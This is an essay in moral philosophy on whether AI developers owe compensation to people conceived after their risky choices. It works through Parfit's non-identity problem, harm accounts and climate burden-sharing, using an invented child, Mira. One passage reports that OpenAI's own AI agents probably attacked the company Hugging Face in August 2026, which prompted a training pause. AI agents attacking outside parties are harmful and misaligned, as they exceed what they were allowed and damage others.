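# The Non-Identity Problem and Compensation Owed to Future Generations for AI Risk

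## What is the non-identity problem, and how does it arise for AI risk?

The non-identity problem in moral philosophy concerns choices that affect which people come to exist. Some of these choices leave later people badly off, but those people would never have existed if someone had chosen differently, so it is hard to say what is wrong with such choices. Philosophers have mostly discussed the problem through examples about having children, using up natural resources and running risks with energy. It also bears on a proposal that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should compensate everyone they expose to danger.

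Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make this proposal in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask what policy should look like if superintelligence, meaning general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive abilities, were to arrive this century. Its arrival would carry some risk of destroying humanity, and every human would bear that risk, whether or not they took part in the project or agreed to it. Even a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be at risk. They argue that fairness norms therefore require that she also receive a commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well. On their view, anyone who gives weight to fairness should want AI development to provide "compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it puts at risk, though they do not try to show that fairness matters.

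They generalise the point into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the "probabilistic harm" that one party's activities impose on others. Such compensation matters most where payment after the event would fail, for instance because the victim is dead or the party at fault has neither the money nor the insurance. They caution in a footnote that if innovators had to pay for the risks they impose but could not collect for the benefits they spread, they might attempt too little, and their incentives could end up worse than under no scheme.

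The people who count as exposed include "at least, all humans who are alive" when the dangerous transition to superintelligence occurs. The words "at least" leave room for people born later without placing them in the set. These people could certainly suffer if the transition went badly but stopped short of extinction. They might inherit a ruined economy, or institutions that nobody can correct any longer. The wording does cover people who will be alive at the transition but were conceived after the decisions that made it dangerous, though it is less clear whether the reason behind the wording covers them.

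### Future people and the time of conception

These people do not yet exist when a developer makes its decisions, but that alone does not prevent those decisions from harming them. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through unharmed. Parfit counts the injury as straightforward harm. He also rejects the common practice in cost-benefit analysis of discounting later effects at a fixed annual rate merely because they are later. At five per cent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

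Leaving the glass is a same-person choice, because the child exists either way. The non-identity problem arises with identity-fixing choices, which change who comes to exist and are far more common than they seem. Each person grew from one egg and one sperm out of millions. If a couple had conceived even a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm would almost certainly have fertilised the egg, and the child would have had only some of the same genes.

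In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit (1983) rests his case on a claim he thinks nobody need dispute, that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed. He leaves open whether they could have existed, which is a stronger claim that philosophers dispute. Some hold that a person could only have grown from the pair of cells from which he or she did grow. Others think a person could have come from different cells, or even different parents. In Parfit's illustration of this second view, if Plato's parents had stayed childless and another Greek couple had had a son who wrote *The Republic*, that son would have been Plato. But people who believe this would still admit that a couple who conceives a month later in fact has a different child.

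Everyone alive could easily never have existed, since almost any change in what their parents or earlier ancestors did would have led to someone else being born instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this the "precariousness" of existence, a term it takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) credits Robert Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with independently discovering an apparent implication, that we have no obligation to promote the well-being of future generations beyond, at most, the next few.

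### Depletion and the Risky Policy

A public policy can unintentionally change when people conceive children. When British miners went on strike in 1974, television closed down an hour early, and Parfit says this alone affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. A policy that changes living standards for decades has a much larger effect, because people marry different partners, and those who marry the same partners have children at different times. The share of the population that owes its existence to the policy grows until, after a century or two, nobody alive in the community would have existed under the alternative. Parfit asks how many people could truly claim they would still have been born if railways had never been invented.

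He builds two cases on this. In Depletion, a community chooses to use up some resources rather than conserve them. Compared with conservation, this makes the quality of life slightly higher for the next two centuries and then much lower for many centuries, though life remains well worth living. In the Risky Policy, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are completely safe for at least two centuries, but one gives a somewhat higher standard of living during that time and carries risks for the further future. The community picks the risky one, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people.

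Parfit compares the Risky Policy with the case of a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. The tank leaks, and again thousands of people die or are injured two centuries later. Checking the tank would not have affected who married whom, so the same people would have existed, unharmed. The technician's laziness is therefore plainly worse for them. The victims of the Risky Policy, however, would never have existed under the safe policy, because other people would have been born instead.

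The Risky Policy is not worse for its victims, whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit that person, a question Parfit thinks one can defensibly answer either way. If it can, the policy benefited its victims. Even if it can't, a life worth living that ends in a catastrophe is not worse for the person than never having existed. The community can therefore know in advance that its choice will be worse for nobody who ever lives, yet most people who think about such cases still believe that there is something wrong with the choice.

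The Risky Policy resembles AI development more closely than Depletion does. Depletion lowers the quality of life gradually and predictably. The Risky Policy brings prosperity earlier but risks disaster, and critics fear that building powerful AI quickly would do the same.

### How the pace of AI changes who comes to exist

The argument that AI will affect which people are born rests on analogy with railways and strikes rather than on measurement, but the mechanism is ordinary. Suppose that AI systems able to do most clerical work arrive in 2029 rather than in 2036. In the years between, firms hire differently. Some people move to cities where they would never have lived, while others stay where they are because the job they would have moved for no longer exists. Two people who would have met at work do not meet. A couple who would have met anyway delays having a child until one of them has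 retrained. Most of the changes are smaller, such as a later train home or an evening spent on a job application, but even these are enough to change which child is conceived.

Superintelligence would disturb daily life far more than this. Bostrom and colleagues describe machines that could replace almost all human labour and growth rates rising by several orders of magnitude. Under such conditions, hardly any couple's plans would turn out as they would have ten years earlier or later.

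The effect is partial at first and then compounds, because a child needs two parents. Among couples who would exist on both a fast and a slow path of AI development, let *q* be the share of their children whom they would conceive on both paths. In the first generation, a share *q* of children exist on both paths. A child in the next generation can exist on both only if both parents do. If people pair off regardless of whether they exist on both paths, *q*² of couples meet that condition, and a share *q* of their children exist on both paths, which makes *q*³ in all. The shares for the next three generations are *q*⁷, *q*¹⁵ and *q*³¹. Even with *q* at 0.9, which is far too high given that a difference of seconds can change who is conceived, the share of people common to both paths falls from 90% to 73%, 48%, 21% and then 4% in the fifth generation. Five generations take something over a century,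 which fits Parfit's guess. *Infinite utility* (2021), a paper on comparing futures that contain infinitely many people, takes the process to its limit, where any two futures eventually have no individuals in common.

Choices about how AI develops would presumably also change how many people are born. Parfit calls these Different Number Choices, and he found them much more puzzling than choices that change who is born but not how many.

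In the first decade after a choice about the pace of AI, nobody could tell which children exist because of that choice. Suppose, however, that we know of one such child. In 2027 a developer must choose between a slow route to advanced AI and a fast one, and takes the fast route, which brings products and profits sooner but carries a greater risk of catastrophe. In 2031 a couple conceives a daughter, Mira. Her life is worth living, and she would not have existed if the developer had taken the slow route.

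If the dangerous transition comes in 2040, for example, Mira will be at primary school. Bostrom and colleagues want the humans alive at the time to be compensated, and that group includes Mira. It also includes the girl in Azerbaijan, if she was already alive in 2027. Both girls run the same risk, and neither agreed to it. But on the slow route, the girl in Azerbaijan would have had the same start in life and faced less danger, while Mira would not have existed.

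Not everyone accepts the facts on which such a comparison rests. *Persons in Prospect* illustrates the problem with people of the twenty-second century who exist only because of couplings that would not have occurred if their ancestors had showered less often, and it notes that this depends on an empirical assumption. Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, goes further. He objects that Parfit's treatment of risky policies ignores the "insignificant-causal-factors rejoinder", the point that a policy is only one trivial factor among the countless causes of any conception. This counts against giving the policy credit for a person's life. It does less damage to the non-identity problem, which requires only that the person would not have existed without the policy, and even a cause as trivial as a television schedule can make that true.

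Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, disputes the assumption about identity instead. He thinks the criteria for being the same person across possible worlds are too vague to support such fine distinctions. On the coarser account he prefers, the same child could be born impaired or healthy, so the non-identity problem does not arise. This is most plausible when one couple has a child a few weeks sooner or later, and much less plausible if Mira's mother would have had a different husband, or no children, under the slow route. The problem probably remains for policies that change who has children together as well as when.

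### The claims that cannot all be true

The philosopher David Boonin treats the problem as an argument in which five plausible premises yield an implausible conclusion. His own example concerns a mother who could delay conceiving. Restated for the Risky Policy, the premises are these:

- Choosing the Risky Policy does not make the victims of the catastrophe worse off than they would otherwise have been.
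- An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
- Choosing the Risky Policy harms nobody else.
- An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
- An act that wrongs nobody is not morally wrong.

It follows that choosing the Risky Policy is not morally wrong. Anyone who finds this conclusion incredible must reject at least one of the premises, though each looks like common sense. The steps from harm to wronging and from wronging to wrongness together express a person-affecting principle, on which an act is wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is bad for some particular person. Parfit summarizes the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone".

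Parfit gives up the person-affecting principle. He asks readers who cared about future generations before they noticed the point about identity whether they cared less afterwards. He did not, and he concludes that the objection to Depletion is just as strong as it would have been if the same people were going to live either way. To defend that conclusion he needs an impersonal principle, one that judges outcomes by how well people fare, whoever they are. Such principles have their own difficulties. The best known is the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one. Other philosophers keep the person-affecting principle and deny that harm always means leaving someone worse off. Boonin's *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) rejects the proposed solutions and accepts the non-identity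 argument's conclusion.

The argument has a gap when applied to the developer's choice in 2027, because the fast route also endangers people who are already alive. If it harms and wrongs them, it may be wrong for that reason, and the non-identity problem does not answer that criticism. But Mira's claim depends on what the choice did to her, and the argument still implies that the fast route did not wrong her, because it did not make her worse off and so did not harm her. Rejecting the last premise, as Parfit does, would allow the fast route to be wrong without wronging anyone, but Mira would still have no complaint of her own.

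The same problem arises in debates about reparations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies non-identity reasoning to American slavery and the Holocaust. Both were clearly wrong because of what they did to their victims at the time. But without them, different couples would have formed, and very probably none of the victims' descendants alive today would have existed. The entry quotes the philosopher Cohen, who wonders how anyone could be entitled to compensation for a wrong without which she would never have lived. Many theorists resist the implication that descendants are owed no reparations. Even so, the example shows that we can know an act was wrong without knowing whom, if anyone, the wrongdoer must compensate.

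### Compensation, beneficence and duties owed to someone

Compensation here means a payment owed to a claimant because the payer imposed a loss, risk or wrong on them. Beneficence means doing good for others who have no such claim. A hospital that pays a patient for a botched operation is compensating her. If it treats a stranger for free because he is poor, that is beneficence, even if the treatment costs as much as the payment.

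The phrase "compensation or benefit-sharing" doesn't mark this difference, which matters little for the girl in Azerbaijan, who has a case for either, but a great deal for Mira. Bostrom and colleagues also offer a reason for sharing that doesn't involve harm. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every human being excellent healthcare and a basic income of $40,000 a year. The case for such a policy would then be stronger than it is now, they observe, because it would do so much good at so little cost. That reason applies to Mira as fully as to anyone, but it would apply equally if AI had never put anyone at risk, so she could receive $40,000 a year for life without any of it being compensation.

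Duties can be directed or undirected. A directed duty is owed to someone, who has a claim to its performance and is wronged if it is broken. Promises are the standard example. If Anna promises Ben fifty pounds but gives the money to a better cause, Ben has a complaint that no bystander has, and only he can release her from the promise. An undirected duty is not owed to anyone in particular. A donor who ought to give something to famine relief and does not acts badly, but no particular hungry person had a claim to the money.

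If the developer owes Mira compensation, its duty is directed, meaning that it is owed to her in particular. She can demand payment or waive it, and the sum should reflect what the developer did to her, not how much she needs or how cheaply it could make her happier. Her claim would stand even if the money could do more good elsewhere. If the developer has only an undirected duty to use its profits well, paying Mira is one of many options, and it may choose to help poorer people instead without doing her an injustice.

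In a note, Parfit limits his conclusion to our general obligations to benefit people and not to harm them, and exempts special relations between particular people, such as promising and friendship. A debt of compensation is also a relation between particular people, but unlike a promise, it arises only from a prior loss, risk or wrong. On the comparison that the five premises require, the fast route has not left Mira with a loss. She does live with a risk, and could die of it in a bad outcome, but she could have avoided that risk only by never existing.

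## Which AI risks fall on people whose existence is already settled?

The developer's choice of the fast route in 2027 is one of many decisions that affect how much danger Mira is in. Developers and governments repeatedly decide how quickly to train new systems, whether to release them and what safeguards to require. Many of those decisions will come after Mira's conception, too late to affect whether she comes to exist.

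The non-identity problem depends on both the person and the decision. It does not arise for people who are already alive when a developer makes a decision, because they do not owe their existence to it. People conceived afterwards may owe their existence to that decision, but decisions made once they exist will put them at risk in the same way as everybody else. Some people will be endangered only by decisions made before they existed. A child conceived in 2090, for example, might inherit institutions that failed in 2040 and that nobody can correct any longer.

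OpenAI made several decisions of this kind in August 2026, after finding that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest planned run of such training on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

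A girl conceived in June 2026 would have existed whether or not OpenAI paused, so if the pause made her safer, it was better for her than carrying on would have been. A boy conceived in 2030 might not have existed without the pause, because even a short change in a large company's plans could alter which child his parents have. But once he is alive, a later decision about whether to stop a training run can leave him better or worse off.

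### Dividing Mira's risk

Suppose Mira faces a 2% lifetime risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The choice of the fast route accounts for 0.8 percentage points, which can no longer be removed by the time her parents conceive her in 2031. The other 1.2 points come from three decisions made after her conception, and Mira would still have existed if any of them had gone the other way. These figures are invented, and nobody could measure real ones this precisely.

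| Year | Decision | Who decides | Added risk | Would Mira exist if it had gone the other way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Take the fast route | Original developer | 0.8 points | Almost certainly not |
| 2033 | Release a system without an outside safety test | Rival developer | 0.6 points | Yes |
| 2035 | Leave a system from 2028 running after its faults come to light | Original developer | 0.3 points | Yes |
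| 2038 | Close a monitoring programme to save money | Rival developer | 0.3 points | Yes |

If the three later decisions had gone the other way, Mira would have been the same girl, but her risk would have been 0.8% instead of 2%. The non-identity argument depends on the premise that the choice did not make her worse off, which is false for these decisions. For them, she is in the same position as the girl in Azerbaijan or the child who steps on Parfit's broken glass.

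The developers can still dispute her claim in the ordinary ways. The system the rival released in 2033 might also have cured an illness she had as a baby, and she would have to weigh that benefit against the danger. The developers might show that the outside test would have achieved nothing, or argue that nobody should have to pay for a risk that never leads to harm, which is a separate dispute. But the girl in Azerbaijan would have to answer these objections too.

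The 2035 decision concerns a system that the original developer built three years before Mira's conception. Its risk still belongs with the 1.2 points, because the developer could have switched the system off in 2035. Parfit's lazy technician is in the same position, since he did not bury the nuclear waste and is at fault only for failing to check the tank. The classification depends on when somebody could last have removed the danger, not on when it began. If engineers found a cheap way in 2036 to remove half of the danger left over from the fast route, and the original developer declined to use it, another 0.4 points would be added to the 1.2. Mira could then complain of 1.6 points out of 2.

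It is fair to blame the later decisions for the full 1.2 points, even though releasing a system in 2033 is dangerous only if the fast route has already made such systems powerful. Someone who strikes a match in a house full of gas is not excused because another person left the tap on. The people who made the later decisions knew, or could have found out, about the danger they were adding to.

### Was Mira likelier to exist on the fast route?

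That leaves the 0.8 points. The philosopher Melinda Roberts thinks that the usual reasoning about such cases misuses probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument in two steps. In Mira's case, the first step is that she could have existed on the slow route. No law of physics would have stopped her parents from meeting there and conceiving at the same moment from the same egg and sperm. This was extremely unlikely, but in 2027 it was also extremely unlikely that the fast route would lead to Mira, because nobody could have predicted which child two strangers would conceive four years later. Roberts holds that these two tiny chances cancel out, so the comparison depends only on how well Mira would fare on each route if she existed, and she would fare better on the slow route.

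Suppose a life without a catastrophe scores 100, and death in a catastrophe and never existing both score 0. If Mira exists, the fast route has an expected value of 98 for her. The slow route, which avoids 0.8 percentage points of catastrophe risk, has an expected value of 98.8. Suppose also that in 2027 her chance of ever existing was one in a trillion on either route. The expected values were then 98 trillionths for the fast route and 98.8 trillionths for the slow route, so by taking the fast route, the developer chose the option that was worse for her.

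This is a fair account of how things stood in 2027. But a claim for compensation comes from someone who already exists, and it compares what happened to her with what would have happened otherwise. Once Mira is alive, her chance of existing on the fast route rises from one in a trillion to certainty, while her chance of having existed on the slow route is as small as before, so the comparison is now between 98 on the fast route and almost nothing on the slow one.

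A lottery works in the same way. Imagine ten million people hold a ticket each, and the organisers can draw the winner on Friday, for a prize of £1 million, or on Saturday, for £1.1 million. Before the draw, each ticket is worth 10p if they choose Friday and 11p if they choose Saturday, so Friday is worse for every ticket holder. They choose Friday, and Ruth wins. She cannot claim that the choice cost her £100,000, because on Saturday she would almost certainly have won nothing. At most she lost a penny, like everybody else. On Roberts's reasoning, Mira's loss would be 0.8 trillionths of a point, far too little to justify a payment. Unlike the people whom the slow route would have produced, the losing ticket holders exist and can complain.

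The entry anticipates this kind of objection and replies that philosophers have widely rejected the simple "but for" test, on which an act harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. It adds that the First Restatement of Torts, an American summary of the law on civil wrongs, had rejected the test by the 1930s. The test does fail in some cases. If a gunman kills a man whom a second gunman was about to kill, the first gunman plainly harmed him, even though the man would have died anyway. But Mira's case has no backup cause that would have done the same damage. Winterbottom (2012), in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, defends a comparative test against several objections and argues that it is the right one for duties to repair wrongful harm.

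Roberts's argument does show that the fast route was no favour to Mira. Judged in 2027, it did not raise her chance of being born, so the developer cannot take credit for her life. The argument may also give the developer a reason, based on the people who will live rather than on an impersonal total, to prefer the slow route, though the entry lists Greene, Smilansky and Harney as critics of the proposal. The argument doesn't apply where a child could not possibly have existed without the condition that burdens her, as with some genetic disorders. A note in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "probabilistic" from "necessarian" readings of how future people's existence depends on our actions, and choices about the pace of AI fall under the probabilistic reading.

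In *The scope of the non-identity problem* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2019), Ramon Das proposes comparisons that begin after a person's birth and so don't require an alternative history. Suppose that French colonial rule left Haiti poor. Phillipe, a Haitian man, would not have existed without it, but he would very probably have been richer if a French family had adopted him as a baby. Das takes this to be what we mean when we say colonialism harmed him. He requires that we can easily imagine the person growing up in the other group, that this would have made a relevant difference to his life, and that the historic event plausibly harmed or benefited the groups themselves. He concedes that American slavery fits less well, because it is far from obvious that a black child would do better with a white family in a mostly white neighbourhood.

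His method could help Mira if AI had ruined her country's economy and spared its neighbours, but not if a catastrophe threatened everyone, because she would have been in the same danger wherever she grew up. Even in Phillipe's case, the adoption shows only that he is worse off than a child in France. Blaming colonialism for that gap depends on the claim about what colonialism did to Haiti, so most of the argument rests on harm to a group.

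### Unpaid compensation as a new wrong

Writers on reparations for slavery have also based claims on wrongs committed after the claimant was conceived. As *Compensation for Historic Injustices* (Cohen 2009) explains, George Sher and Bernard Boxill separately argued that wrongdoers owe their victims reparation and wrong them again by failing to provide it. Suppose a freed slave has a daughter and never receives the reparation he is owed. She would not have existed without slavery, but she would still have existed, and grown up in more comfort, if her father had been paid when she was five. The failure to pay him therefore left her worse off. If nobody repairs her loss, her own children are harmed in the same way, and the chain of unpaid debts continues to people alive today.

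Mira's claim runs through only one earlier generation, her parents, who were alive in 2027 and were endangered by the fast route. Suppose the original developer owed them $5,000 for this and still has not paid in 2032, when Mira is a baby. Paying then could not change who she is, and the money would cover a warmer flat or a few months of childcare. But if the developer had paid in 2028, her parents' plans would probably have changed enough for them to have a different child, so Mira can complain only about the failure to pay since 2031.

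The resulting debt depends on how much Mira lost because her parents did not receive the money, not on the 0.8 points. That loss could be close to $5,000 if they would have spent the money on her, and nothing if they would have spent it on a motorbike. The argument gives her a claim arising from the fast route, but it does not show that the fast route harmed her.

The case is simpler if the developers owe something to Mira herself. If she has a claim to compensation for the 1.2 points, they wrong her again every year they fail to pay her or someone on her behalf. She already exists, and the money would make her better off.

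The version that relies on the debt to her parents has a gap. The developer owed the $5,000 to them, not to her, and we don't usually think an unpaid debt wrongs everyone who would have gained from its payment, such as the local bicycle shop. One possible reply is that Mira has a claim on her parents for a decent upbringing, and the developer interferes with that claim by knowingly withholding money they need to provide one. This distinguishes Mira from the shop, but less clearly from a landlord whose tenants are behind on the rent, since the landlord also has a claim on them.

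Herstein (2008), in *Historic Justice and the Non-Identity Problem*, raises three objections to what he calls the subsequent-wrong solution. One is that the solution cannot distinguish the descendants of victims from other people who happened to have an interest in the earlier payment, because it leaves out the role of group membership in historic injustice.

He also points out that some harms skip generations. The chain must start with a victim who had a right to payment and did not get it, but in Parfit's Risky Policy nothing goes wrong for two hundred years. If an AI system were certain to stay harmless until 2150, nobody alive in 2027 would have a claim, and the people it injured in 2150 would have no unpaid claim to inherit. The dangers that Bostrom and colleagues describe, by contrast, threaten people who are alive when the technology arrives.

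Herstein's remaining objection is that the solution justifies redress for the wrong reason. Descendants who demand justice for slavery mean that slavery harmed them, not that somebody later failed to pay compensation. Winterbottom raises a related difficulty: explaining why we should concentrate on the historical injustice when so many others took place between then and now. This matters a great deal if reparations are meant to acknowledge what happened, but less to a claimant who mainly wants the money. Mira would still have to accept that choosing the fast route, which is probably what she resents most, did not wrong her. In *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals* (2009), Herstein tries to restore that complaint by arguing that harm to a group can also harm the people whose identity depends on belonging to it.

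Old debts may also lapse. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (2025) defends redress against the view that, if circumstances change enough after an injustice, the present demands of justice can override the demand to repair it. If AI had made everyone rich by 2060, a developer might well use that view to argue that Mira's parents' $5,000 was no longer owed.

### Who pays when early choices drop out

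Climate ethics has the same division between old and recent causes, and there it affects large sums of money. Someone who accepts the non-identity argument seems unable to say that cutting emissions quickly will be better for future people, since the cuts will change who those people are. In 2022 Lukas Tank replied that the climate is now changing so fast that many of those who will suffer badly are already alive or at least conceived. Emitting more than necessary harms them in the ordinary sense, which is enough to justify rapid cuts. Corvino (2025) calls this the fixed-identity argument in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*.

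Corvino accepts this as an answer to what should be done, but argues that the non-identity problem still changes who should pay. People who base climate justice on harm usually want countries that polluted heavily in the past to bear more of the cost. About a third of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry came before 1980, while more than 70% of people now alive were conceived after that date. If the non-identity argument is right, the old emissions did not harm these people, so nobody owes them compensation. The cost of dealing with those emissions must then fall on whoever can best afford it, or on nobody in particular.

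Many later emissions also came too early to harm people now living. Corvino estimates that rapid cuts from 1980 onwards would have changed the identity of everyone born since 1990, about half of the world's population. Recent emissions also do not always come from the countries that polluted most in the past. Before 1980 the countries of today's European Union emitted more than six times as much as China, but in 2023 China emitted 8.4 tonnes per person and the European Union 5.6.

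Corvino considers whether Sher and Boxill's argument could justify compensation for the old emissions after all, using five generations of thirty years each. The first generation's emissions cannot have harmed the fifth, but they harmed people in between, and failing to compensate those people could have harmed the fifth. Corvino doubts that this works for the climate. The early polluters did not know their emissions were dangerous, so even if we hold them liable for the damage, we can hardly blame them for not paying a debt nobody knew about. The size of the loss that reached the fifth generation is also very hard to work out, since parents may have gone without so that their children did not have to. Sher admitted that the amount would be vague.

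AI developers have less of an excuse. Bostrom and colleagues published their case for compensating everyone at risk in 2020, seven years before the choice in Mira's story, so a developer in 2027 could not say that nobody had thought of the idea. It could say that nobody knew how large the risk was, but that is a reason to dispute the amount owed, not to ignore the debt. Measurement is also easier because there is one generation to trace instead of four.

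Corvino's main point also applies to the two developers in Mira's story. Suppose compensation is $1,000 per percentage point of risk. If all the risk counted, the original developer would owe Mira $1,100 for taking the fast route and leaving the old system running, and its rival would owe her $900. If only decisions made after her conception counted, the original developer would owe $300 and the rival would still owe $900. The original developer, which started the race, would then pay a quarter of the total compensation instead of more than half.

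Mira could still receive the full $2,000 under a mixed scheme that Corvino allows for, in which recent polluters pay for the harm they did and those most able to bear the remaining cost pay the rest. If the two firms are equally rich, each would add half of the missing $800, so the original developer would pay $700 and its rival $1,300. If the original developer had gone bankrupt, the rival would have to pay the whole $800 on top of its own $900. The rival would pay this extra money because it can afford to, not because of anything it did to Mira, so the extra money would not be compensation.

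One could avoid this result by saying that a choice harms people whenever it leaves them below some minimum standard, even if they would not exist without it. But Corvino notes that anyone who accepts this view doesn't need the fixed-identity argument, because the view would already explain why the world should cut emissions for the sake of people not yet conceived. It would be inconsistent to use one idea of harm to decide how much to cut and another to decide who pays.

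The compensation owed also depends on how far ahead the danger lies. Economists estimate the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does over its whole time in the atmosphere, and Corvino expects the figure to be lower if it counts only harm to people whose identities are fixed at the time of emission. The same holds for AI. Most people alive in 2040 will have been conceived by 2027, so a developer that chose the fast route in 2027 would owe nearly the full amount for a catastrophe expected in 2040. It would owe almost nothing for one expected in 2150, even if just as many people were likely to die.

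## Can a choice harm someone who would not otherwise have existed?

The remaining 0.8 points of Mira's risk come from the developer's choice of the fast route in 2027. The argument that this choice did not harm her depends on the counterfactual account of harm, which measures harm by comparing how a life goes with how it would otherwise have gone. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) describes the account as intuitively plausible but lists five serious objections to it. One is the non-identity problem, and another is that the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting her.

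Suppose, again with invented figures, that the feared harm from the fast route occurs in 2040. Mira survives with scarred lungs, which will cost her $400,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The girl in Azerbaijan suffers the same injury. AI's early arrival has also made each girl $150,000 richer over her lifetime. On the slow route, the girl in Azerbaijan would have had healthy lungs and $150,000 less, so the choice left her $250,000 worse off, and the developer owes her that amount. Mira would not have existed on the slow route, and her life is still worth living, so on this account she has no loss and the developer owes her nothing.

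Comparing Mira's condition with how things stood before the choice doesn't help, because she did not exist in 2027. *Baselines and Compensation* (Kamm 2003) discusses Leo Katz's suggestion that creating someone with an unavoidable health problem is like giving her half a loaf rather than taking away half of a loaf she already had.

Yet people sometimes seem to owe damages to someone they have left better off. In his unfinished draft *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, McMahan imagines a taxi driver who carelessly crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's arm. She misses her plane, which crashes on take-off and kills everyone on board. The driver's carelessness saved her life, but McMahan thinks it would be unfair if this luck excused the driver from paying. The developer also did some good by accident, since it neither intended nor foresaw that Mira would exist. But the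 passenger can ask the driver to make her as well off as she was before her injury, while Mira had no earlier condition to restore.

### Harm without comparison

Some philosophers reject the comparison. On the non-comparative account, as Gardner (2014) defines it, an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state whose badness does not depend on a comparison with another state she would or could have been in. Scarred lungs are bad for Mira in this sense whatever would have happened on the slow route.

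Seana Shiffrin defended a version of this view in 1999. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* describes her best-known example. A rich man wants to give away some of his money but can do so only by dropping gold bricks from a hot-air balloon. A brick breaks the arm of a man below, who never agreed to this. The injured man keeps the gold, so he may well be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he can still demand damages for his arm.

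A rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out owes him nothing. Shiffrin explains the difference by saying that the rescuer causes a small harm to prevent a larger one, while the man in the balloon causes the same harm to provide a "pure benefit", meaning a good that does not consist in preventing harm. Similarly, you may burn someone's arm without his consent to save his face from burning, but it is much less clear that you may do so to make him extremely handsome. The counterfactual account cannot easily make this distinction, because it puts harms and benefits on one scale and gives equal weight to equal gains and losses.

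The handout also suggests that the cases differ because a drowning man would agree to a broken arm, while we can't assume that someone hit by gold would. Shiffrin replies that the cases would still differ even if both men were equally likely to agree. She adds that if the difficulty is that people value benefits differently, it is just as hard to know whether a future child would agree to be created.

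Shiffrin considers coming into existence a pure benefit, because nobody was in a worse condition beforehand. The developer therefore can't set the value of Mira's life against her injury. Nor can it deduct the $150,000 if the money merely made a comfortable life more comfortable. The baseline is healthy lungs, so the developer owes Mira the full $400,000. It would owe the girl in Azerbaijan the same amount, not $250,000. Until Mira is injured, however, she is not in any of the bad states on which Shiffrin's account depends. Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm is a separate question. If it is, her 0.8 points would be worth $800 at $1,000 per percentage point.

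In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) uses a similar idea to explain why such choices are wrong. In her example, a community considers a laxer policy on radioactive waste, which would be more convenient but would leave later people with deformities, burns from acid rain and fatal cancers. The policy would also change which people exist later. Harman holds that causing a person pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms her even if she would not otherwise have existed. On this view, even a surgeon who removes an appendix harms the patient, but the operation is permissible because the same patient would suffer more pain and die without it.

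Harman grants that the waste policy has a similar consideration in its favour, since its victims would not otherwise exist to enjoy the good things in their lives. But if the community rejects the policy, other people will live instead and enjoy benefits of their own. The two sets of benefits roughly cancel out, which leaves the serious illness caused by the policy to be weighed against the inconvenience of rejecting it. The policy is wrong because the alternative provides parallel benefits without parallel harm.

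The fast route fits this pattern if its only advantage is that the developer gets its products and profits sooner. It fits less well if the slow route would delay a medicine that people already alive in 2027 need, because then either route would leave some people ill. A developer that could show this might have acted permissibly in harming Mira, as the surgeon does in harming the patient. Harman does not say whether the developer would then owe Mira anything.

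### Would parents have to pay as well?

One objection is that these accounts condemn ordinary parents, because every child will feel pain and die without having agreed to it. Shiffrin accepts that all parents impose burdens for which they can be liable. She thinks this helps to explain why the law can make them support their children. She doesn't expect many lawsuits, because plenty of families already provide enough and people often don't demand what their relatives owe them.

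Kamm finds this hard to believe. Shiffrin counts having to make moral choices among the burdens that parents impose, but Kamm thinks it is part of what gives human life its value. Kamm also argues that creating a child is unlike dropping gold. If the man in the balloon could avoid breaking bones by dropping smaller bricks, he should do so, even though the people below would receive less gold. If parents should follow the same rule, it would be better to create very happy, long-lived rabbits, which never face a moral choice or know that they will die, than to create human beings. It would also be wrong for the man to drop the bricks if he couldn't pay for the injuries, whereas it isn't wrong for parents to have a child whom they can't compensate for the ordinary troubles of life.

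These objections are good reasons not to treat parents as wrongdoers, but much weaker reasons not to treat the developer as one. Scarred lungs are not part of what makes a human life valuable. The developer could also have accepted a smaller gain with less danger, which is what Kamm thinks the man in the balloon should do. The comparison isn't perfect, because the smaller bricks would still have fallen on the same people, while the slow route would have produced other children.

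Harman's test separates the two cases more clearly. Parents can't choose to have a child who will never suffer, so ordinary procreation has no alternative with the same benefits and none of the harm. But under Harman's test, it is wrong for a woman to conceive a child she knows will be deaf when she could wait two months and have a different child who can hear. The developer's choice would be wrong for the same reason, if the slow route was as good in other respects.

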